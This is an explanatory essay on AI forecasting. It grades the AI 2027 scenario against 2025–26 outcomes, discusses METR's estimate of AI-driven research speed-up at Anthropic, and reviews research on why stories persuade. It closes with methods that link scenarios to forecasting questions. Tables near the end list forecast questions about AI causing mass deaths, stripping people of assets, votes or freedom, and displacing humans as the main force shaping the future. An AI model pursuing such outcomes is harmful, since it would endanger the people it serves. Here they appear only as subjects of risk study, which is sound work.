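Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander placed the story at about the 80th percentile for speed, which means roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. (The chance of the whole story coming true is far smaller, because every added detail is another thing that can go wrong.)

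The distinction affects how the scenario should be graded. If 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, that will be only mild evidence against someone who gave it a one in four chance. But readers were bound to take a title with a year in it as a forecast for that year, and the explanatory note did not appear until seven months after publication.

### Sixty-five per cent of the predicted pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the first nine months of the scenario with what happened. It gives each quantity a pace multiplier, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, until October, which is a third of the predicted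 pace.

| Measure | Compared with the story |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | Far behind: 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85% |
| OpenAI's market value | Behind |
| How much AI speeds up software research | Far behind |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
| Task time horizon at 80% success | On pace or a third behind, depending on the curve used |
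| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Slightly ahead: about $20 billion, against $18 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. They combined the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the type of average. Without grouping by category, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered those figures less informative. In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

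These differences matter because the pace can be used to redate the rest of the scenario. The dates in the table come from stretching the scenario's timeline at a constant rate, starting from April 2025.

| Pace | The story's January 2027 arrives in | The story's December 2027 ends in |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

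Lifland and Kokotajlo did this calculation for 65% and got much the same dates. They then moved the first date to mid-2028 and the second to mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

### The wrong curve

The time horizon has two grades because the scenario's website originally showed the wrong curve. The graph was supposed to show how the horizon would grow in the story, but its curve did not come from an actual run of the forecasting model. The website's owners replaced the curve in December 2025, after eight months. Measured horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the original curve.

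Either comparison is defensible, because the corrected curve is a better test of the model and the published one is a better test of what the public was told. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures. But a forecast is supposed to be fixed before the outcome is known, and a correction made afterwards turned a clear miss into a hit.

### Marking their own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo also chose the measures, the categories and the method of averaging. They published every quantitative prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, and their headline figure was close to the least favorable of the averages, so they don't seem to have slanted the overall result. They judged the descriptive passages more generously. For example, AI 2027 described coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs like Slack and Teams. They didn't find that agents were used this way especially often,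 but thought the spirit of the prediction was correct.

A critic at the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of how useful AI is in practice. On the measure most central to the scenario, how much AI speeds up research, the estimated gain was only 17% of the predicted gain. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

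Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful. AI 2027 has its fictional company, OpenBrain, earning $35 billion in 2026. By July of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, so the larger of the two had at least $50 billion. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because customers can pay a lot for AI that does little to speed up AI research.

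### Later, then earlier

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have changed several times. The table shows two authors' median dates for AI that can take over coding at a leading company. The definition of this milestone changed slightly after 2025.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
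| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates first moved later mainly because of changes to the model. A revision in July 2025 made the model's median 1.5 years later. By April 2026, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, coding agents were improving faster than they had expected, and Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

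Critics complain that the model's dates depend too much on assumptions that the data can't settle. The most serious example is whether the time horizon grows exponentially or faster. Suppose AI can do four-hour tasks and needs to manage tasks of about 2,000 hours, or one working year. That takes nine doublings, which is three years at four months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, nine of them take only about two years, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. The first few doublings take almost the same time in both cases.

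Lifland and colleagues accepted this criticism in August, writing that the disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions". This was partly why they turned to forecasts based on coding uplift, which they think depend less on the shape of the curve. Lifland's forecast was still very uncertain, with a 10% chance of automated coding by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median moved two years earlier between January and August 2026, which suggests that no single date in the table deserves much confidence.

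### METR's estimate

The next change was larger and relied heavily on METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there, from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They took no payment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

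The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口*, reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's internal index of test scores and gained about 29 in the year from October 2025. METR estimated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

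METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more at the start. It was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version "had multiple plausible interpretations".

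Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models first appeared in 2024, so they can't easily explain a further change of pace in late 2025, but another new training method might.

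### The update of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined its two estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and concluded that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the baseline and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds 0.72, which gives about 1.7. The same calculation gives very different results with other figures that METR considered possible.

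| Overall pace | AI's share of the extra speed | Pace due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 80% | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 2.9 | 80% | 2.5 |

They estimated that a research speed-up of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. In February, the speed-up had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario, but nine months later it was the main reason to think the scenario had been too slow.

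All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to make these forecasts.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
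| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on figures from one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or its models improved for some other reason, several of the dates will be too early.

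The February 2027 date is especially doubtful. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose METR's findings are five times as likely if the true speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. Starting from 4%, the chance rises only to about 17%. To reach even odds, the findings would have to be 24 times as likely. Anyone who thinks 1.7 is probably right must therefore think the August model was badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues do think so, and offer several possible explanations. But keeping only the matching runs means treating METR's uncertain estimate as a fact while still relying on the model for everything that happens next.

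### Evidence about the unresolved part

In a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's post on the forum LessWrong, one of the scenario's authors pointed out that all of them expected the main events to come after 2027. The scenario's defenders can no longer give that answer, so its record so far matters more.

AI 2027 was right that agents would become useful to programmers before the general public adopted them, and that revenue would grow very fast. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, could have predicted both. These successes are good evidence that Kokotajlo and his co-authors understand the technology and can predict its progress a year or two ahead, and some evidence that AI will automate coding fairly soon. They are much weaker evidence that superintelligence would follow within a year of automated coding.

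Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance that AI will automate coding by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance that, if it does, superintelligence will follow within a year. The chance of both is 12%. If the early record persuades the reader to raise the first figure to 60%, the chance of both rises to 18%. Revenue and benchmark scores in 2025 give little reason to change the 30%.

Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 record should count for something, "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He noted that AI 2027 covers fewer years than his 2021 story but more technological changes, including entirely new kinds of AI system. The 2021 story also stopped before AI began to speed up its own development, so its success doesn't test his judgment about that stage.

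METR's estimate bears on the later part of the story, which depends on feedback from AI speeding up AI research. The estimate suggests that AI already speeds up research noticeably, but in the story the speed-up keeps growing. OpenBrain's overall progress is about five times as fast as normal by June 2027, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's progress in October 2026 was about twice its earlier pace. If a similar investigation next summer still finds a figure near two, the feedback will be much weaker than the scenario requires, however well the scenario predicted 2025. A figure of four or five would be strong evidence for the scenario, and no earlier trend could have predicted that part of the story.

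## Why stories about the future persuade

Many readers took AI 2027 as a forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2027, although its authors' median dates were later. Stories about the future often convince people more than the evidence justifies. Psychologists and economists have tested several possible reasons, mostly in experiments unrelated to technology.

### Detail makes a forecast seem likelier

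In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of various events in the following year (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, more than three times as high.

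The two figures can't both be right. Any future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, so the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Judging the combination more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. Canadian students made the same mistake about disasters. They put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, but the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood at 3.1%.

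Tversky and Kahneman think the causal link between the events is responsible. People can easily imagine relations breaking down if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, which raises their estimate for the whole story. To test this, they asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question instead combined one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, 29% made the error.

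Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can make an event seem more likely. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When told only that he might have killed an employee, 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the finding said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, although this can't be more likely than his having killed the employee for any reason. In a scenario about AI, a race between two rival companies may make a reckless decision more believable in the same way.

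Expertise gives little protection against judging a combination of two things more likely than one of them alone. Practising doctors ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases on average. In the best-known version of the experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better when they rated both statements, but 36% still made the error.

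The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed how general such errors are. He argued that many of them disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In that version, 65% of students gave a higher answer to the second question. When asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, 25% did, and only 11% did when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

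Estimating counts doesn't always help, though. One group of students expected about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing" in four pages of a novel. Another group expected fewer than five seven-letter words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, even though these include all the "ing" words. And someone who reads a single scenario about the future seldom has the simpler claim to compare it with.

A long scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a scenario has five independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

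| Steps | Chance of all, at 80% each | Chance of all, at 90% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |

The steps in a good story usually aren't independent. The table still applies if 80% is the chance of each step once the earlier ones have happened. But if 80% is the chance of each step considered separately, and all five depend on the same cause, the chance that all five happen could be as high as 80%.

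The 33% is the chance of that particular story, and other routes might lead to the same ending. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps and declares its ending unlikely is therefore also mistaken. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios make it easier to see how a plan could succeed, through a series of likely steps, than how it could fail, through any one of many unlikely mishaps. The five-step plan fails 67% of the time, even though each step will probably go well.

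### Imagining makes it so

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. On the day before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Afterwards, each group considered the victory it had imagined more likely than the other group did.

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that doing so made them more confident that it was true. He argues that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and consider how well it fits what they know, without putting the same effort into the alternatives. Tešić and Hahn still describe the effect of explanations on confidence as a consistent finding, and add that people find simple explanations more believable.

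In a field experiment published in 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter sent researchers door to door in Arizona to talk about cable television, which was new to the participants. The researchers told some householders about its advantages and asked others to imagine enjoying them. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47% of those who had imagined the advantages subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only been told about them. The experiment covered only about 80 households, and it measured whether people wanted cable television rather than whether they expected it to spread.

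Organisations often use scenario exercises to make people less certain of one future by having them consider several. Tetlock tried this with experts, using detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Foxes, the more accurate forecasters in his main study, were more prone to this than hedgehogs. Hedgehogs could dismiss the stories that conflicted with their theory, while foxes found something plausible in each.

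For example, suppose an expert gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After thinking through a vivid story for each, the expert raises them to 55%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 135%. Dividing each figure by the total restores 100%, but the probabilities are now about 41%, 33% and 26%. The likeliest outcome has lost nine percentage points, although the expert has no new evidence. A forecaster can catch the impossible total by adding up the probabilities, but the shift towards the less likely outcomes is harder to notice.

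### What people remember a day later

Stories also last longer in memory than figures. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested this with 985 people online. Participants learned about three imaginary products and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each would be positive. They knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so their estimates started at 50%.

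Each participant saw a statistic about one product, such as that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another product, they saw a single review with a story, such as a customer's account of stale sushi and a rude waiter. They saw nothing about the third. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later, and accurate answers raised their chance of winning $30.

| | Statistic | Story |
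|---|---|---|
| Average change in estimates at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average change remaining after a day | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 33% |
| People who recalled what kind of information they saw and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

A single negative review and a statistic of 4 positive reviews out of 13 should each lower an estimate of 50% to roughly a third. People did not overreact to the stories at first, when the statistics had slightly more influence. By the next day, the stories had more than twice as much influence as the statistics. Only 7% of participants remembered the exact statistic.

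The gap seems to arise mainly because people confuse similar memories. When Graeber and colleagues increased the number of products from one to three and then to six, the advantage of stories grew. Asking people to imagine a typical review while they looked at a statistic made the statistic's effect last longer. Among people who correctly remembered what they had seen, there was almost no difference between stories and statistics.

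This could matter a great deal for technology forecasts, because someone who follows AI may read dozens of percentages and dates that are easy to mix up, but only a few detailed scenarios. Still, the experiment lasted one day and used invented products. No similar experiment has shown that readers remember a scenario about AI for months after they have forgotten survey results.

### Absorbed readers object less

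People who are caught up in a story may not stop to question it. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) reports experiments with a true story about a psychiatric patient who murders a young girl in a shopping mall. In one experiment, 69 students read the story and answered 15 questions about how absorbed they had been. They then circled any "false notes", passages that seemed wrong or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 false notes on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed half.

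That difference doesn't prove that absorption made readers less critical, because noticing mistakes could instead have kept readers from becoming absorbed. Green and Brock had tried to control absorption by asking some students to imagine themselves as a character and others to look for difficult words, but these instructions made little difference. More absorbed readers agreed more strongly with the story's message on all four measures of belief, but only one of those differences was statistically reliable.

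Their last experiment, with 258 people and a different story, provides better evidence. This time the instructions reduced absorption, though only from about 64 to 59 on a scale from 15 to 105, and readers' beliefs moved less towards the story's message.

Labelling the story as fiction usually made little difference to how absorbed readers were or what they believed afterwards. In an experiment with 274 students, Green and Brock presented the same text as a news report, a short story or a doctor's dream. About a third later misidentified whether it was true, even though the label appeared on every page. A scenario writer who says at the start that the story is only an illustration can't count on readers to remember that.

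A claim may keep influencing people even after a clear correction, especially if a story supported it. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) showed 1,500 people verdicts from analysts on four imaginary companies. For two of the companies, a story supported the verdict. Participants then learned that the verdicts for two companies, one with a story and one without, were really about a different company and therefore worthless. After this correction, the verdict without a story still moved estimates by about 1 percentage point, while the verdict with a story moved them by 4.2 points. Video had a somewhat larger effect than text, though the difference could have been due to chance.

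The remaining effect was small, and it disappeared when Musolff and colleagues used neutral stories. But people were more confident in the estimates that a false story had distorted. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them, so asking readers whether a scenario has swayed them is not a reliable check.

### Stories against statistics

Direct comparisons don't show that stories generally persuade better than statistics. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, call the results mixed. A small meta-analysis from 1997 found that statistics were more persuasive. Another, from 2015, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. A 2021 review of messages about vaccination found that stories did better than statistics about half the time, usually by very little.

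Stories do better in some narrower comparisons. According to Green and Appel, people understand and remember them more easily than explanatory texts, and resist them less, even when the attempt to persuade is obvious. A meta-analysis of longer-term effects found that stories changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than other messages did, but found no significant advantage for beliefs.

Stories and tables of figures are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. Which one persuades more also depends on how good the argument is. In one set of studies, stories made people examine arguments less closely. This suggests that a story helps a weak argument, but that strong evidence may be more persuasive when presented plainly.

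If the 2015 result applies to predictions, a survey may do more than a scenario to change a reader's beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, while a scenario may do more to make the reader act. However, most of this research concerns health, advertising and social issues, where the audience can often check the claim or act on it soon.

### Confident forecasters get the attention

Forecasters have to reach an audience before they can persuade it. In his study of political experts, Tetlock found that those the media consulted most tended to forecast less accurately. This correlation could arise because journalists choose people who sound certain, or because experts become more certain when journalists keep calling them.

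Hedgehogs speak in a way that suits interviews, because they keep adding support for the same conclusion, while foxes add qualifications that make theirs harder to summarise. In their essay for Cato Unbound, Dan Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover", while foxes often said "however". Foxes are also at a political disadvantage because, as Tetlock observed in his 2007 talk, they borrow ideas from every side and so annoy people on all of them, whereas hedgehogs annoy only their political opponents.

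Robin Hanson, the economist who described history as a series of growth modes, suggested in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock that people read commentators less for accuracy than to be entertained, to seem well informed, or to associate themselves with an impressive person or an attractive philosophy. When he tried to sell companies prediction markets for forecasting their own sales and deadlines, they usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but they still weren't interested.

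Hanson argues that managers can benefit from overconfidence. A manager who promises too much may push a team harder and get more done, while an accurate forecast that a project will probably be late could reduce support for it. The same reasoning might apply to the head of a technology company who predicts a breakthrough within a year. Hanson's explanation is plausible, but he supports it mainly with his own experience and what others told him rather than with measurements.

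There is better evidence that people choose vaguer language when they want to persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two experiments comparing people who had an incentive to persuade with people who did not. In one, members of the public told others how likely certain events were. In the other, academic researchers described research findings to policymakers. The incentive made people 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers, and they succeeded in persuading their audiences.

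Policymakers Lab's research summary *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* attributes the choice of words over numbers to a dislike of lying. An expert who knows that an effect is small may be unwilling to state a false number but willing to call the effect "substantial". A forecaster who says that AI will "transform" an industry can likewise exaggerate without stating a false number.

### Vague claims and hindsight

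Vague wording also makes a forecast look more accurate in hindsight. Suppose a futurist makes ten predictions, each of which can be read in two ways, and each reading has an independent 30% chance of coming true. A grader who picks one reading of each prediction in advance should expect three hits. Accepting either reading afterwards raises that to about five, because the chance that at least one of the two comes true is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Kurzweil's claim to have been right 86% of the time benefited from generous readings of this kind.

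Memory makes the problem worse. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students for the probabilities of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Later they asked the students to recall those probabilities. When students believed an event had happened, most remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. This hindsight bias affects audiences as well as forecasters. A reader who now thinks capable chatbots were bound to arrive will give little credit to someone who predicted them, and will not mind much if someone who claims to have predicted them has no record of it.

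Audiences also tend to hear more about hits than misses. If a thousand commentators each confidently predict a different event with a 1% chance, about ten of them will be right. Those ten can bring up their success in later interviews, while hardly anyone has a reason to mention the other 990. Hanson mentions a large media company in Washington that dropped a project to collect commentators' track records, reportedly because readers weren't interested.

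### What stories are good for

None of this shows that a persuasive story is false. The Istanbul experiment shows that at least one of the two estimates was wrong, but not which one. The forecasters who gave a 0.14% chance of a break in relations may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If 0.47% was a sensible estimate for the invasion and the break together, the estimate for the break alone should have been at least 0.47%, and the story would have helped forecasters avoid an estimate that was too low.

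Another question from the same experiment fits this explanation. The forecasters gave a 0.22% chance that American oil consumption would fall by 30% in 1983, and a 0.36% chance that it would fall that much and prices would rise dramatically. That gap is much smaller than the one for Poland. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who imagine such a fall already think of high prices, so mentioning them adds less.

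Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is possible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also note that a specific statement can be more useful than a safe one. "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" is less likely to be right than "between 3% and 12%", but it gives a listener more information. Someone who judges a scenario only by its chance of being entirely correct will prefer the vaguest version.

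Stories also explain how one event leads to another. Barron and Fries, economists who study persuasion, define a narrative as a causal explanation that makes sense of a collection of events. A trend line can show when AI systems will complete month-long tasks if progress continues at the same rate, but not what would happen if a chip shortage slowed research. A story can show this, and forecasters can turn each causal link in it into a question.

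The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs with a similar argument in his reply to Gardner and Tetlock. He distinguished forecasts of what will happen from forecasts of what a policy would change, and thought a few firm principles were more useful for the second kind. His example was Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down, shortly before a decade in which both were high. A single success picked out afterwards is weak evidence for a method, but Cochrane is right that Tetlock's questions mostly tested the first kind.

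A story's causal structure can make a false assumption more convincing, because the rest of the plot depends on it. Green and Appel describe experiments in which readers were more likely to accept a claim as true if it caused later events in the story than if it was only mentioned in passing. The difference was still there two weeks later.

Finally, stories can get people to prepare for events they would otherwise ignore. Cochrane thinks just naming what could go wrong is useful, because people can then make a contingency plan. If a power station relies on diesel generators to cool its reactor in an emergency, a story in which someone forgets to fill the tank may prompt a worthwhile check, even if the story is unlikely and the person checking doesn't believe it.

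### Numbers can persuade too much as well

Structured forecasts are persuasive too. *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision-Making* (Basiouny, 2025) reports research from the Wharton School in which people making decisions strongly preferred numbers to words or graphs that gave the same information. More precise numbers can also seem more trustworthy. *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (InvestmentNews) describes a study by Danny Oppenheimer at the University of California, Los Angeles, which found that people considered an adviser more reliable for citing a return of 6.4% than for citing one of 6%.

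Extra precision helps only if the adviser has the knowledge to support it. AI Impacts' date of 2047 for machines that can do every task sounds more exact than "around the middle of the century", but a reader who sees only that date can't tell that asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years.

People may even keep using forecasts they know are worthless. During the Second World War, the young statistician Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-long weather forecasts had no value and advised his superiors to stop using them. According to Gardner and Tetlock, he was told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

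But numbers don't always make a forecaster more credible. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* describes two experiments that tried to reproduce an earlier finding that forecasters gain credibility by using numbers instead of words. Numbers made forecasters more credible when they gave an event a low probability and were wrong, but words did when a low-probability forecast was right. For high-probability forecasts, the choice made no difference. Words were clearer for conveying recommendations and numbers for conveying probabilities, so the researchers advise experts to give forecasts in numbers and keep them separate from advice.

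## Combining methods in decisions about advanced AI

Governments and companies preparing for advanced AI can use stories and probabilities together. A good story suggests what might happen and why, and forecasters can then estimate how likely it is. Several groups have therefore tried using stories to come up with questions for forecasters to answer.

### Scenario planning at Shell

Scenario planning grew out of nuclear strategy, where planners had no past cases to learn from. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, recount that RAND's first attempt to calculate a nuclear strategy called for a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers to overwhelm Soviet air defences. The planes would carry no bombs because the United States lacked the fissile material to arm them. Herman Kahn, who later co-wrote *The Year 2000*, thought that imagined wars could give planners some of the experience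 they lacked.

The oil company Shell took up the method around 1970, and the French planner Pierre Wack became its best-known practitioner. His first scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, and managers found them little help. In the next set, he explained why the main oil exporters, some of which already earned more than they could usefully spend, might prefer to leave oil in the ground. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their exports, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Wack did not claim to predict the date. He said he wanted to change how managers saw the world, so that they would recognise a new situation when it came. Admirers say that Shell reacted faster than its rivals, but most of the evidence for this comes from the planners.

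Many planners now choose two important uncertainties, take the extremes of each, and describe the four worlds that result. They then work backwards to ask what could have produced each world. In 2020 RAND published four scenarios for China's position 30 years later, called triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Those cover nearly everything that could happen, so a government can't tell from them which to prepare for. In Mechanical Dolphin's interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic complained that some scenario planners act as if nobody could know anything about the future.

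### Breaking scenarios into questions

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed linking each scenario to a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would show whether it was coming true. Each question has to be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. For the scenario "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020, and whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. China did not gain control of the island by that date, and its official growth figure for 2023 was about 5%.

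How far those answers should lower the chance of a triumphant China depends on how likely the events were in the other scenarios. Suppose an analyst gives each of the four scenarios a 25% chance, and thinks a certain sign has a 20% chance of appearing if China is heading for triumph and 5% otherwise. If the sign appears, the chance of triumph rises to 57%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 22%. To learn much whether or not a sign appears, the analyst needs signs that are fairly likely in one scenario and unlikely in the rest.

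Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. Forecasting the signs is useful because the probabilities can change before anything happens. If good forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a Chinese move on Itu Aba from 10% to 20%, the US Navy could use that information at once. Forecasting a varied set of signs also makes it harder to read too much into one event. Nobody can score the 20% and 5% in my example for decades, but they are at least easier to dispute than one overall forecast for 2050.

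Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried something similar in the same month with *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), which linked crowd forecasts to scenarios relevant to policy. More recently, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman set out a fuller procedure for RAND and Metaculus in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Planners write scenarios, divide them into driving forces and observable signals, and turn the signals into forecasting questions. They then use the forecasts to revise the scenarios, and re-examine their assumptions when an answer surprises them.

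### Conditional trees

An analyst can write hundreds of questions about AI, and most of the answers would change nobody's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore looked for a way to find the useful ones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening.
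2. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with exact criteria.
3. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event, and what their own forecast of extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't.
4. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer would change a person's belief on average.

The average weights each answer by its probability, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning whether the extinction would occur. They compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

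| Question | Came from | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.3% |
| AI systems take away many people's assets, votes or freedom of movement | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.7% |
| Success in aligning very advanced AI | Platform | 0.28% |
| Kurzweil's bet with Kapor on the Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |
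| Human–machine intelligence parity | Platform | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from forecasting platforms. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction. The scores also depend on what eight people expected to think later, and people may not update as they expect to. For policymakers, the bigger drawback is that the two most informative events are disasters. A government that waited for either would learn a good deal about the risk, but too late to prevent the first harm.

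### Two months of argument about AI risk

The institute also tried to find out why people disagree so strongly about AI risk. In the spring of 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find evidence that would resolve their disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. The two groups read, argued and proposed questions for eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

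| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

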